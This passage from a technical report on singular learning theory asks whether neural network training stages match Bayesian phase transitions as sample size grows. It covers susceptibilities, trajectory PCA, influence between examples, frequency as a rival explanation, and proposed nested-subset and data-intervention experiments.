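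The study shows that the endpoints of training can follow a Bayesian transition in n, at least for one attention head, strong regularization and a task with a known solution. It compares endpoints at different sample sizes, so it does not show that a single run passes through the same patterns in the same order. However, Lavie and colleagues cite earlier work in which two-layer transformers first ignored the context, then used the frequencies of single tokens in it, and finally used pairs of tokens. That matches the order in which linear attention changes as the dataset grows.

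Converting sample size to training time may not be as simple. In their theory for linear attention, the sample size needed for copying grows as L^(3/2), where L is the sequence length, while the training time in Muşat and colleagues' simplified transformer grows as L². The models and tasks differ, but if both results applied to the same network, the conversion would change with L.

#### What better training can and cannot fix

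Longer training ensures that the network has stopped changing, but the network can still be in the wrong phase, as happened in the autoencoder runs that stayed in 5+. Longer training on a fixed subset also makes memorization more likely.

Training with several seeds shows how much the endpoints vary. The share of seeds that end in a phase depends on how many starting points lead there, so it doesn't measure the phase's share of posterior mass. For example, all the seeds could end in a phase that holds 1% of the mass. Averaging predictions across seeds reduces noise in the measurements but not this bias.

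Adding noise of the right strength turns gradient descent into stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), but this sampler can get stuck in one phase. Even the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) got stuck in one phase on the autoencoder.

One could partly correct for this by estimating the local free energy of each phase that the seeds reach and weighting the phases accordingly. This again requires reliable values of λ, and it still omits any phase that no seed reached.

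### Measuring an onset

A researcher has to decide when a structure counts as present. The threshold can be fixed, such as 80% accuracy, or relative, such as 90% of the network's own final score.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, compared fixed and relative thresholds on public checkpoints of language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 91 simple tasks, including copying, forming plurals, translation and arithmetic, by when the model passed the threshold. The average rank correlation between models (1 means the same order and 0 no relation) was about 0.8 or higher with fixed thresholds and about 0.5 with relative ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can reach a fraction of its own best score early without being able to do the task.

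Relative thresholds would be especially misleading on nested subsets, because the networks trained on the smallest subsets are the weakest. Noise alone could push a structure that barely forms at n = 256 past 90% of its final strength. The same absolute threshold should be used for every subset and checkpoint.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, avoided thresholds by locating the sharpest upward bend in a curve. For a measured quantity f and a spacing Δ, the onset is the point t with the largest value of

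[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

In three training runs of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, attention heads specialized in grammatical relations shortly before the model's scores on a grammar test rose. When this specialization was suppressed during training, the model did not acquire the more complex grammatical abilities. Structures can therefore appear in a particular order because the later ones depend causally on the earlier ones.

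The sharpest bend in a curve can move if the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Nested subsets usually double in size, so researchers who use this method should plot training steps on a logarithmic scale too.

Doubling also limits the resolution. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, previous-token heads appear in one stage and induction heads in another, and the two stages end exactly one doubling apart. Structures whose onsets in n are closer than that could easily tie. Liu and colleagues had about 20 checkpoints per model for 91 tasks, so their rankings must contain many ties.

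### Comparing the two orders

If the onsets of the five structures were in random order, they would match the order in training steps exactly with probability 1/120, as in the ranking test. Four other orders differ from it by one swap of neighbours, so the probability of a match with at most one such swap is 5/120, or about 4%.

This calculation assumes that all 120 orders are possible. If C cannot form without B, and B cannot form without A, only 20 remain, and the chance of an exact match rises to 1 in 20. A good set of structures should therefore contain few such dependencies. Researchers also have to check the dependencies they expect, since plausible ones are often wrong. Liu and colleagues built tasks by combining simpler ones, for example by asking for a word's plural in capitals. Of 76 cases, 54 followed the expected order. In the other 22, the combined task emerged before at least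 one of its parts.

#### How much agreement to expect

Two runs with identical settings do not learn everything in the same order. The agreement between their orders is a reasonable upper limit on the agreement to expect between the order as sample size n grows and the order over training steps.

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, compared the order in which 48 small GPT-2 models, differing only in their random seed, learned linguistic skills. They tested the models on 96 skills every 100 steps. All the models learned 64 of these skills to above chance level. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.743. When they shuffled the ranks of one model in each pair, none of 1,000 repetitions produced an average that high. For three skills chosen to match stages of language learning in children, 46 of the 48 models learned them in the same order.

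This ceiling has several weaknesses. Evanson and colleagues defined acquisition as reaching 90% of a model's final accuracy, and they warn that noise can make poorly learned skills seem to be acquired early. Subject-verb agreement in simple sentences was among the last skills acquired, while some apparently harder ones came first. The models were also trained on the same small dataset about ten times. Most skills began to improve within the first 300 steps, so the order mainly reflects how fast each one improved.

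Agreement between different models can be just as high. Using a threshold of 80% accuracy, Liu and colleagues found correlations from 0.64 to 0.93 over 45 pairs, with an average of 0.81. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) also describes a stable order across training runs: first whether a verb takes an object, then broader classes of verbs, then relative clauses.

Five structures are too few, because even agreement close to the GPT-2 ceiling could be due to chance. For five items, 14 of the 120 possible orderings (about 12%) give a rank correlation of at least 0.7 (author's arithmetic). With ten structures, a correlation of at least 0.743 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

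The ceiling also has to account for noise in both orders. If the correlation between seeds is 0.74 for the order in steps but only 0.60 for the order in n, two measurements of the same underlying order would correlate at about √(0.74 × 0.60) ≈ 0.67. A result of 0.65 would then be close to the ceiling. Averaging the onsets over several seeds raises the ceiling. By the standard formula for averaged measurements, five seeds would raise a correlation of 0.743 to about 0.94 (author's arithmetic).

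The shuffling should also differ between repetitions. With only one shuffle, the subsets have the same accidental gaps in every repetition, so if a rare construction is missing from the first 4,096 sequences, its onset in n will be too late every time. Repeating the whole series takes a lot of computing time, but the amount is predictable. The eleven runs of Wiegand and colleagues took about 249 hours in total on one graphics processor, roughly twice as long as the largest run alone (author's arithmetic). Running every subset for as many steps as the largest would take about eleven times as long as that run.

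A correlation near the ceiling would show that the structures appear in the same order whether data size or training time increases. It would not show why, since a common cause, such as how often each structure is useful in the data, could produce the same order in both cases.

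## Matching stages by susceptibilities and trajectory principal components

An onset reduces each structure to a single number, so two networks could acquire ten structures in the same order and still have little else in common. A stricter test would place every network in a shared space and find which checkpoint of a long run most resembles a network trained on a subset of the data. The coordinates could describe how the network's parts respond to changes in the data, or what the network outputs on a fixed set of inputs.

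### Responses to a change in the data

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) proposed coordinates of the first kind, called susceptibilities. The term comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a weak magnetic field. Here a small change in the data distribution takes the place of the magnetic field.

Take one component C of the network, such as an attention head, and sample weights around a checkpoint w* with the same pull that the LLC estimator uses. Let φ be the rise in loss, L(w) − L(w*), when only the weights of C vary. Now make one example slightly more common in the data, say the token y after the context x, by giving it a share h of the distribution. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes with h, starting from h = 0, divided by nβ. Baker and colleagues prove that it equals

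χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where ℓ(w) is the loss on that one token. The covariance uses the original, unchanged data, so the same weight samples give the response to every token.

If χ is negative, changes to C that make y less likely tend to raise the overall loss. Baker and colleagues then say that C expresses y. If χ is positive, changes to C that make y more likely tend to raise the overall loss, so C suppresses y.

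Suppose a network has two heads, A and B, with one weight each, a and b. Its data consist of repeated names and word endings, in equal numbers. Near the checkpoint a = b = 0, the losses rise above their starting values by

- 3a² − b² for repeated names
- 3b² − a² for word endings
- a² + b² on average

With nβ = 5 and no pull, a follows a normal distribution with variance 0.1, so a² has variance 0.02. When only a varies, φ is a², and the loss on repeated names exceeds the average by 2a². The susceptibility of head A to repeated names is therefore −2 × 0.02 = −0.04. Its susceptibility to word endings is +0.04, so head A expresses repeated names and suppresses word endings. Head B's susceptibilities have the opposite signs.

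Defining the susceptibility as a rate of change gives the same answer. If repeated names gain a share h, the average loss for head A becomes (1 + 2h)a², and the mean of a² falls from 0.1 to 0.1/(1 + 2h). The slope of this mean at h = 0 is −0.2, and dividing by nβ = 5 gives −0.04. A negative susceptibility means that more of this data would confine the head's weights to a narrower range.

### Recovering a known circuit

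Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities in a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer. Hoogland and colleagues had already identified this model's training stages, LM1 to LM5. Baker and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, including code, patents and emails. They sampled weights at nβ = 30 with a localization strength of γ = 300 and a step size of 0.001, using four chains of 100 draws each and batches of 16.

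They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to each layer separately. The first component accounted for 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. All heads contributed about equally to this component, which separated word endings, repeated patterns and closing brackets from spaces and the starts of words.

The second component accounted for only 1.83% and 0.39%, but it separated the induction circuit (the induction heads, the previous-token heads and one head that attends to the current token) from all the other heads. The circuit expressed repeated patterns that the other heads suppressed. The same division appeared in all four training seeds, although the analysis used no information about which heads belonged together. The third component was more loosely connected with heads that match brackets.

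These susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the loss on a token or with the effect of switching a head off, so they are not redundant with either. But the signal of interest is a very small part of the total, so a distance between networks computed from raw susceptibilities would mostly measure the first component. A matching experiment would have to rescale the components or follow the second one separately.

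Some of the first component may come from how the covariance is estimated. Baker and colleagues take one of the averages in the covariance from samples in which all the network's weights vary, and the others from samples in which only one head's weights vary. This adds a term that depends on how much a token's loss rises when the whole network is perturbed, and that term is nearly the same for every head apart from its scale. Repeating the analysis using only each head's own samples would show how much the term contributes to the first component.

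### Following the responses through training

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) tracked the same susceptibilities over training in *Embryology of a Language Model*. Each token has 16 of them, one per head. They mapped 260,000 tokens with UMAP, which reduces points to two or three dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together.

At step 900, the end of LM1, the map hardly separated different kinds of token. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, roughly stage LM4, repeated patterns moved away from the rest. The second component's share of the variance among these tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. This fits the earlier finding that induction heads appear in LM4. However, Wang and colleagues used the known stage boundaries to choose the four checkpoints for their maps, so the maps are not independent evidence of those boundaries.

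They also plotted the average susceptibility of each kind of token at more checkpoints. For repeated patterns, it began to rise slowly around step 2,000 and then rapidly sometime before step 10,000. The rise therefore started well before the stage in which induction heads appear, much as the circuit's heads begin to work together before their attention patterns change.

The maps also revealed a separate group that nobody had noticed in this model, made up of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces. Wang and colleagues call it the spacing fin. Tokens further out along the fin tend to have more spaces before them, in one case 665. The model apparently learns to distinguish these tokens by the number of preceding spaces, perhaps by counting, but the researchers have not explained the mechanism. The fin began to form around step 1,000 and developed over several of the known stages, without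 adding a new boundary between stages.

The first three principal components do not show the fin, so a matching experiment restricted to them would miss it. UMAP preserves small-scale structure but distorts large distances. Wang and colleagues kept only patterns that appeared across a wide range of UMAP settings, but an experiment that needs distances between networks should still use the original susceptibilities.

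All four seeds had a spacing fin at the end of training, but in only two of them had the fin broken away from the other tokens and later rejoined them. Runs can therefore reach similar structures by different routes, which limits how closely a sequence in n could match any single run.

### Joint trajectory PCA

Coordinates of the second kind come from a network's outputs. Joint trajectory PCA turns them into paths in five steps:

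1. Choose a fixed set of inputs.
2. Write each checkpoint's outputs on those inputs as one long row of numbers.
3. Stack the rows from all checkpoints of all runs into a single table, and subtract the mean of each column.
4. Find the principal components of the table.
5. Project every row onto the first few components, and join the points of each run in order.

Carroll and colleagues used this method on their regression transformers. Their inputs were 512 sequences from a task included in every training list. With 16 predictions per sequence, each row of the table has 8,192 numbers. Each checkpoint gets one row, so 24 runs with 2,203 checkpoints each give 52,872 rows (author's arithmetic).

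The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance. The first tracked each network's loss on the shared task and so measured progress. The second tracked the difference between ridge regression and memorization. Carroll and colleagues computed the components without either solution and added both to the plot afterwards as points. The paths show the detour described earlier. For task lists of intermediate length, they bend towards ridge regression before turning to memorization, and the bend grows with the length of the list.

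The remaining 72.5% of the variance lies outside this picture, so two networks that are close together in it may still behave quite differently. Carroll and colleagues avoided this problem by also measuring distances to the two solutions using all the outputs. PCA gives more weight to periods with more checkpoints, so checkpoints at equal intervals gave noticeably different paths from checkpoints spaced logarithmically. The number of inputs mattered much less, and 16 sequences gave similar results to 512.

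#### The version with susceptibilities

Baker and colleagues applied the same steps to susceptibilities at 29 checkpoints of one language model. Each row contained the 16 heads' responses to one kind of text at one checkpoint, so the paths correspond to different kinds of text, not different training runs. The first three components explained 85.78%, 10.76% and 1.63% of the variance.

All heads contributed to the first component. The second component separated a previous-token head from six second-layer heads that predict common token sequences. The two induction heads contributed strongly only to the third. These results broadly agree with the analysis of the final checkpoint, although the circuit is now split between two components. The total of about 98% is not comparable to Carroll and colleagues' 27.5%, because a table with 16 columns can vary in far fewer ways than one with 8,192.

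Comparing separate networks in this way is also difficult because heads have no fixed identity. In the language model's second layer, the induction heads were heads 6 and 7 in one seed, head 0 in another, head 6 in a third, and heads 1 and 3 in the fourth. So two networks with the same circuit could have very different rows. Starting every network from the same weights may help, but it does not guarantee that the same head takes the same role. A safer method is to compare tokens with one another, by multiplying each pair's susceptibilities head by head and adding up the products. The sum does not change if two heads swap places. Comparing outputs instead of susceptibilities avoids the problem altogether.

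### The matching experiment

This comparison uses the subset-trained networks from the previous section and the checkpoints of one long run. Researchers would test them all on the same inputs, which should be in none of the training sets, and place them in one space. If they use PCA, they should give the two groups equal total weight. Otherwise the few subset-trained networks would have almost no effect on the components, because there are thousands of checkpoints.

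The next step is to measure the distance between every subset-trained network and every checkpoint. The table shows an invented example.

| Subset size | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 4,000 | Step 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The nearest checkpoints are those at steps 1,000, 4,000 and 2,000, with a total distance of 4. But this match goes backwards in training between the second subset and the third. An order-preserving alignment has to assign each larger subset to the same checkpoint or a later one. The best such alignment is 1,000, 4,000 and 4,000, with a total distance of 5. For larger tables, a computer can find it row by row with the rule

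C(i, j) = D(i, j) + the smallest C(i − 1, k) with k ≤ j

where D is the distance and C is the lowest total for the first i subsets when subset i goes with checkpoint j. The increase from 4 to 5 is the cost of requiring the right order.

An alignment of this kind always exists, even between unrelated networks, so finding one proves little. A more informative test is whether the alignment predicts when a structure left out of the fit will appear. For example, researchers could fit the alignment with word segmentation, spacing and brackets, leaving out all inputs that contain repeated patterns. If induction heads first form on a subset of 8,192 sequences, and the alignment pairs that subset with step 6,000, the heads should appear near step 6,000 of the long run. Researchers could repeat this with each structure left out in turn. Using the same alignment for a second training seed would be a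 stricter test.

Researchers should compare these predictions with those of a simple baseline that pairs each subset-trained network with the checkpoint that has the same loss on new text. If the baseline predicts the missing onsets equally well, the more elaborate coordinates have not improved the predictions.

Anyone running this comparison should also report how close the matches are. A network that has memorized a small subset may lie far from every checkpoint, and the procedure will still assign it to one. The distance between two seeds of the long run at the same step is a reasonable standard. If the subset-trained networks are several times further than that from their matched checkpoints, the alignment does not show that they are in the same phase as those checkpoints.

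Networks trained for a single pass are useless as evidence here, for the reason given in the previous section, but they are a good check of the method. They are almost the same as checkpoints, so the alignment should recover the known conversion from sample size to training steps, which is the number of sequences divided by the batch size.

Measuring susceptibilities in large networks is expensive. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 measuring all 384 attention heads of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model at one checkpoint. At that price, measuring 20 checkpoints and 11 subset-trained networks would cost about $155,000 (author's arithmetic), plus the cost of training. Preliminary work suggests that a selection of heads might be enough. Recording outputs is much cheaper. Baker and colleagues also do not expect PCA alone to find the interesting structure in larger models, and they say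 the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood.

### Changing the temperature at one checkpoint

Varying the inverse temperature β around a single checkpoint takes less compute than training many networks. As with the tempered posterior discussed earlier, raising β imitates a larger sample only as long as the sampled loss is close to its average over the true distribution.

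A temperature sweep can show which directions in weight space the data would constrain at each effective sample size. It can also compare the free energies of two known regions. Lee and colleagues point out that the derivative of the free energy with respect to an example's weight is the expected loss on that example. Integrating the average total loss over a sweep from β = 0 therefore gives the local free energy of the region, with the pull in place of the prior. Comparing the free energies of two plateaus, computed with the same pull, would include the difference in the constants, which the ranking test leaves out.

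Such a sweep covers a limited range. Baker and colleagues' model reads texts of 1,024 tokens and averages the loss over those tokens. At nβ = 30, the data have as much weight as 30 predicted tokens in an ordinary posterior, or about 3% of one text (author's arithmetic). Matching a realistic dataset would require raising nβ by many orders of magnitude and using correspondingly small sampling steps.

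The pattern of susceptibilities can also change misleadingly during a sweep, even when the network stays in the same bowl-shaped valley. In the two-head example with a pull of γ, head A's susceptibility to repeated names is −4/(2nβ + γ)². With γ = 300, raising nβ from 30 to 300 shrinks this susceptibility by a factor of about 6. If all the losses that depend on head B were ten times steeper, B's susceptibilities would shrink by a factor of 49, so B's response would fall from 16 times A's to about twice A's. The heads would seem to have changed in relative importance.

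No such sweep can reveal a jump to a distant phase. With γ = 300, a solution at distance r from the checkpoint has a penalty of 150r² in log probability. At nβ = 30, a solution whose loss is one nat lower gains only 30 in log probability, so the penalty outweighs the gain at any distance above about 0.45 (author's arithmetic). A smaller γ would lower the penalty, but the sampler would still have to cross any barrier between the two solutions, and a higher β would make that harder.

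### Smooth curves without stages

The main objection to trajectory PCA is that it can show apparent stages in a process that has none. In a random walk, each step is independent of the previous ones, but positions close in time are still close in space. The first principal component therefore separates early positions from late ones, and the second separates the middle from both ends. These components look like half a cosine wave and a full one when plotted against time, and they form a smooth bend with a turning point halfway through when plotted against each other. Carroll and colleagues warn about this and cite Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) and Shinn (2023) for the mathematics.

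A high share of variance in the first two principal components is not evidence of stages, because a long random walk in many dimensions would also produce it. In such a walk, the k-th component holds 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second (author's arithmetic).

Carroll and colleagues treat the bend towards ridge regression as meaningful only because separate evidence supports it. The loss on new tasks reaches its minimum at about the time the trajectory turns. The size of the bend also depends on the number of tasks, which an artefact of smoothness would not explain.

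The problem is worse for a matching experiment. If researchers ran one PCA on the subset-trained networks and another on the checkpoints, both would produce the same cosine waves, and the two curves would align closely even if the underlying sequences were unrelated random walks. Projecting both sequences into a single shared space removes this error. But both start with poor predictions and end with better ones, and this common trend could be enough to align them.

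Controls can show whether the sequences match more closely than smoothness and a common trend alone would produce. For a random-walk control, researchers would replace each sequence with an artificial one that has the same starting point, number of positions and step sizes, then apply the same PCA, alignment and prediction of missing onsets. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of prediction errors to expect by chance. The artificial steps should vary most in the same directions as the real ones, since otherwise the walk is too easy to tell apart from training.

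A time-shuffled control keeps the real checkpoints but puts them in random order to test whether the order matters. The test is easy to pass because shuffling also destroys the smoothness that any trained network would show. Shuffling whole blocks of neighbouring checkpoints keeps some of that smoothness and makes the control harder to beat.

The most demanding control is smooth drift, in which the artificial network's outputs move gradually from those of the first checkpoint to those of the last, at a speed that reproduces the real loss curve. Every structure strengthens on the same schedule, and there are no stages. If this control predicts the missing onsets as accurately as the real checkpoints do, the result reflects a shared trend in the loss and is not evidence of matching phases.

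### Influence between examples

A different signature is the effect of one training example on another. Lee and colleagues measured this influence as −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ), the negative covariance between the losses on examples i and j under the local posterior. It is closely related to a susceptibility, but uses the loss on another example in place of a component's loss. A negative value means giving more weight to example i would lower the loss on j.

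They predict that influence will change at a transition. If the posterior has a share p of its mass in one phase and 1 − p in another, then

Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = average covariance within the phases + p(1 − p) · Δᵢ · Δⱼ

where Δᵢ is the difference in the average loss on example i between the phases. The last term is largest at p = ½, the critical sample size.

As an invented example, let the covariance within each phase be 0.01, and let the loss on i fall by 0.4 and the loss on j rise by 0.3 from the first phase to the second. Far from the transition, the influence is −0.01, so i helps j. At the transition, the last term is ¼ × (−0.4) × 0.3 = −0.03, which makes the total covariance −0.02 and the influence +0.02, so i harms j. After the transition, i helps j again. Influence can also change permanently if the covariances within the two phases differ.

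Lee and colleagues tested this in a small linear network that learns the features of eight plants and animals. The network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. The example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" during the first step and harmed it during the second. The influence peaked when the network began to make each new distinction.

Retraining the network without "dog" gave a similar pattern. The researchers had chosen the sampler settings that agreed best with retraining, so some of this agreement comes from selection. But an exact calculation from the network's learning equations, which uses no sampler, gave the same pattern. In another experiment, removing an example for a short period did the most damage when its influence peaked.

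Pythia language models showed similar changes. The influence of repeated patterns on one another began to change around step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. Earlier work had found a similar rise and fall in Pythia's induction circuit. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training and later had the opposite effect. In a separate small language model, giving extra weight to repeated patterns when the induction circuit was starting to form sped up the formation of induction heads much more than doing so earlier.

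These results show that influence changes with the stage of learning, but a peak in influence does not prove that a Bayesian transition is occurring. The prediction assumes a posterior divided between two phases, while the measurements come from samples near a single checkpoint, which will usually include only one phase. In the linear network, the learning equations alone produced the peaks.

Influence could still make the matching experiment more precise. Researchers can measure each Δ directly, as the change in loss on an example from one plateau to the next. The product ΔᵢΔⱼ then predicts which pairs of examples should have a peak in influence and in which direction. Eight kinds of token give 28 pairs to check, but the predictions are not independent, because eight values of Δ determine them all. The same pairs should change in the same direction among subset-trained networks on either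 side of the corresponding onset in n. This comparison is between examples, so it doesn't depend on which head performs which role.

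## Results that would refute the correspondence

Even if the nested-subset experiment succeeds, and ten structures form in the same order as the dataset grows and as training proceeds, the posterior need not be the reason. A common pattern appears many times even in a small dataset and contributes to the gradient in almost every batch, so a network could learn common patterns first in both cases. The same might be true of easy patterns. A good test of the correspondence therefore needs an outcome that frequency and difficulty do not predict.

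### Frequency as a rival explanation

*Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises the evidence from word learning. In 2022, Chang and Bergen found that the order in which language models learn words depends mainly on how frequent the words are. For children, a word's length and how concrete its meaning is also matter. In 2024, Chang and colleagues followed one million held-out tokens through five training runs. The models learned frequent tokens and tokens in short, common contexts earlier.

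Frequency also affects the sample size n at which onset occurs. A word that makes up one in ten million tokens has about a 90% chance of being absent from a random subset of a million tokens (author's arithmetic), and a network can't learn the word from a subset that doesn't contain it.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a case in which frequency alone determines the order in which the network learns skills. Each input specifies one of five skills and contains 32 bits. Each skill has its own three relevant bits, and the network must report their parity, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The k-th skill appears with probability P_k, proportional to k^−(α+1). With α = 0.6, the first skill makes up 59% of the examples and the fifth 4.5% (calculated for this report).

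Their simplified model has two adjustable numbers per skill. The product of the two, R_k, measures how well the model has learned the skill, and S is its target value. Under gradient descent with a small learning rate η, the strength changes with training time T as

dR_k/dT = 2η · P_k · R_k · (S − R_k)

Growth is slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the target. The skill is half learned at

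T_k = log(S/R_k(0) − 1) / (2η · P_k · S)

If all skills start at the same strength, T_k is proportional to 1/P_k.

For dataset size, Nam and colleagues assume that a network needs a fixed number D_c of examples of a skill to discover which bits matter. A dataset of size D contains about D · P_k examples of skill k, so the skill emerges at

D_k = D_c / P_k

Setting D_c = 800 roughly fitted two-layer networks trained on either one skill or all five. This value implies that the first skill is learned at about 1,350 examples and the fifth at about 17,700 (author's arithmetic).

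Both onsets are proportional to 1/P_k, so the skills emerge in the same order on both scales, and the same conversion factor links training time to dataset size for every skill. An experimenter who measured only onsets would see support for both the order claim and the timing claim, although the derivation uses no posterior. The skills also emerged in the same order in a third set of experiments, where Nam and colleagues varied the network's width. In a transformer trained with α = 0.9, emergence times again grew as k^(α+1).

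### Where frequency and the posterior disagree

Frequency also enters the free energy formula, because learning a common skill lowers the average loss by more. In the parity task, learning skill k lowers the loss by P_k · S²/2. If every skill raises λ by the same amount Δλ and the constants are equal, the critical sample size satisfies

n / log n = 2Δλ / (P_k · S²)

and the most frequent skill again comes first. All five skills are parities of three bits, so similar values of Δλ seem likely. The experiment therefore cannot separate the two accounts by order.

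*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) describes a similar sequence for a learner that uses the exact posterior. As the sample size n grows, features cross a detection threshold one at a time, strongest first. So a network that learns strong or frequent features first is not evidence against the correspondence either.

The two formulas space the skills differently. If the free energy formula is set to match the first parity skill at 1,350 examples, its log n factor puts the fifth at about 24,900, while the other formula puts it at 17,700 (author's arithmetic). This difference is large enough to measure, though unequal constants could hide it.

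Skills must differ in Δλ for the two formulas to disagree more clearly. Suppose skill A appears in 20% of examples and raises λ by 12, while skill B appears in 10% and raises λ by 3, with S = 1 for both. Under the frequency formula, A emerges in half the time B takes. Under the free energy formula, B emerges first, at n ≈ 350, and A follows at n ≈ 800.

Even if B did come first in training, that could be because B is easier to learn. A solution that requires many precisely set weights may also be hard for gradient descent to find. The learning coefficient would then predict the order of training because it correlates with search time, not because training follows the posterior. Researchers can check this by training a network on each skill alone and recording how many steps it takes. The most useful pairs of skills are those for which these training times predict one order and the critical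 sample sizes predict the opposite order.

### Changing the data to swap the prediction

An intervention can test the correspondence more directly than comparing existing skills. Researchers would change the data so that the predicted critical sizes of two structures swap, while keeping the frequency of each pattern fixed, and check whether the training stages swap too.

In one possible design, a network learns two lookup tasks, each matching 64 codes to 64 answers. Task 1 appears in 12% of the sequences and task 2 in 8%. The answers follow a simple rule in one task and are random in the other. The researchers then swap the rule and the random table between the tasks. Each code still appears as often as before, and a network still gains as much from learning each task.

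Suppose learning a rule raises λ by 4, learning a random table raises it by 20, and learning either one lowers the loss by 0.2 on the sequences where it appears. With equal constants, the critical sizes are as follows (author's arithmetic).

| Task with the rule | Critical n, task 1 | Critical n, task 2 | First by free energy | First by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 2 | 7,430 | 1,890 | Task 2 | Task 1 |
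| Task 1 | 1,180 | 11,700 | Task 1 | Task 1 |

If training always learned task 1 first, the order claim would fail. If the order swapped, frequency alone could not explain the swap, but difficulty still might, since a rule may be quicker to find than a table. The experiment therefore needs the separate training times. The researchers should also measure the λ values before looking at the order of the stages in the mixed runs.

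No published experiment does all of this. Two experiments from 2026 come near it from different sides.

#### Reweighting tokens and choosing between rules

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities in reverse to find which change in the data would produce a desired response in the network's components.

They first applied this to the induction circuit in the small language model studied by Hoogland and colleagues. They selected the tokens that the second principal component associates with the circuit, mostly repeated patterns, and multiplied their weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models at each setting. When the multiplier was 0, induction heads hardly formed. When it was 2 or 4, they formed earlier than normal. Models trained with the normal weight typically had one induction head, while those trained with four times that weight often had three.

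This shows that the method finds tokens that matter for the circuit. The result cannot distinguish the posterior account from the frequency account, because multiplying a token's weight by 4 has much the same effect on the average loss as making the token four times as common. Both the frequency account and the free energy formula predict that the circuit forms earlier, the latter because the drop in loss is larger.

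Their second experiment comes closer. Transformers learned to judge whether a sequence of brackets was correctly formed. The training data left out every sequence that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order. A network could therefore classify all the training data correctly either by checking the nesting or by only counting the opening and closing brackets. The omitted sequences show which rule it has learned, since only the nesting rule rejects them.

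The two rules have the same training loss, so the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ if the constant terms are ignored. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training sequences that should raise λ more for one rule than the other. They made two new datasets by adding more sequences of each type, measured the LLCs of 15 existing networks on them, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset and on the original.

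| Training data | Intended effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" sequences | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| Extra "almost equal" sequences | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, more for nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts agree with the measured change in the difference between the LLCs. On the first new dataset, all 100 networks learned to count. The second dataset had the desired effect, but for a reason Wang and Murfet had not intended. They suggest this may be because they used a formula for very small changes to predict the effect of a large one.

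This is good evidence that a quantity from the Bayesian theory can guide what gradient descent learns. No training sequence favors one rule over the other, so the preference must come from something else. That could be the Bayesian quantity, but it could also be how easy each rule is to learn. The "almost nested" sequences end with two extra closing brackets, which a network can detect by simple counting, so they may teach it to count early in training. Comparing how fast networks learn the two rules on each dataset would help to separate these explanations.

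The bracket experiment also tests which solution a network ends with, not the order of its stages. The solutions have equal loss, so there is no trade-off between loss and λ to produce a critical sample size in the usual way. A direct test of the order claim would apply the same method to two structures that form one after the other.

#### Changing only the order of the data

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, kept the training data fixed and changed its order. They trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens, split into samples of 2,048. One ordering was random. The other three sorted the samples by the age at which people typically learn their words, by word frequency, or by the variety of their verbs. Models from 14 million to 410 million parameters were trained on all four orderings, and a model with 1 billion parameters was trained on only the random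 and verb-variety orderings.

To find training phases, the study fitted a hidden Markov model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states, using 14 statistics of the weights such as norms and singular values. A single fit to the 14-million-parameter runs gave all four orderings the same sequence of states, but the time spent in each state differed. Sorting by word frequency kept the network longer in the second state, and the other two sorted orderings kept it longer in the third.

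Suppose four training runs use the same samples in different orders and go through the same sequence of stages, but the stages last for different lengths of time. At first sight, this result supports the claim that the Bayesian sequence predicts the order of the stages and counts against the claim that it predicts their timing. The posterior after all the samples does not depend on the order in which they arrive, so random nested subsets would give one Bayesian sequence for all four runs. The shared sequence of stages fits that, but the different durations would rule out a single timing function that holds for every ordering of the samples.

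Both conclusions are uncertain, though. Elgaar and Amiri did not measure LLCs or calculate critical sample sizes, and nothing links their five states to phases of the posterior. Statistics that drift steadily, such as weight norms, could also produce the same sequence of states in every run even if training had no distinct stages. The free energy formula assumes a random sample of the data, but the early samples in a sorted run are not random, so a proponent could reasonably exclude these runs from the timing claim.

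The sorting also changed the type of text. For example, ordering by word frequency put more computer code near the beginning. As a control, Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb ordering in a small model, which removed most of its advantage in accuracy. This shows that the direction of the ordering affects performance, but it does not separate the effect of verb variety from that of the change in subject matter.

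The study holds the total frequency of every pattern fixed, which reweighting does not. A closer test would keep the ordering random, hold these frequencies fixed, and vary something that changes a structure's λ.

### Results and the claims they refute

The table lists five results that would count against the correspondence. A result that refutes one claim also refutes every claim that implies it.

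| Result | Claims refuted | What could be wrong instead |
|---|---|---|
| A replicated transition lowers the loss without raising λ | All four | The constants differ; a checkpoint is not near a minimum; the estimate depends on the sampler; both checkpoints are in one phase |
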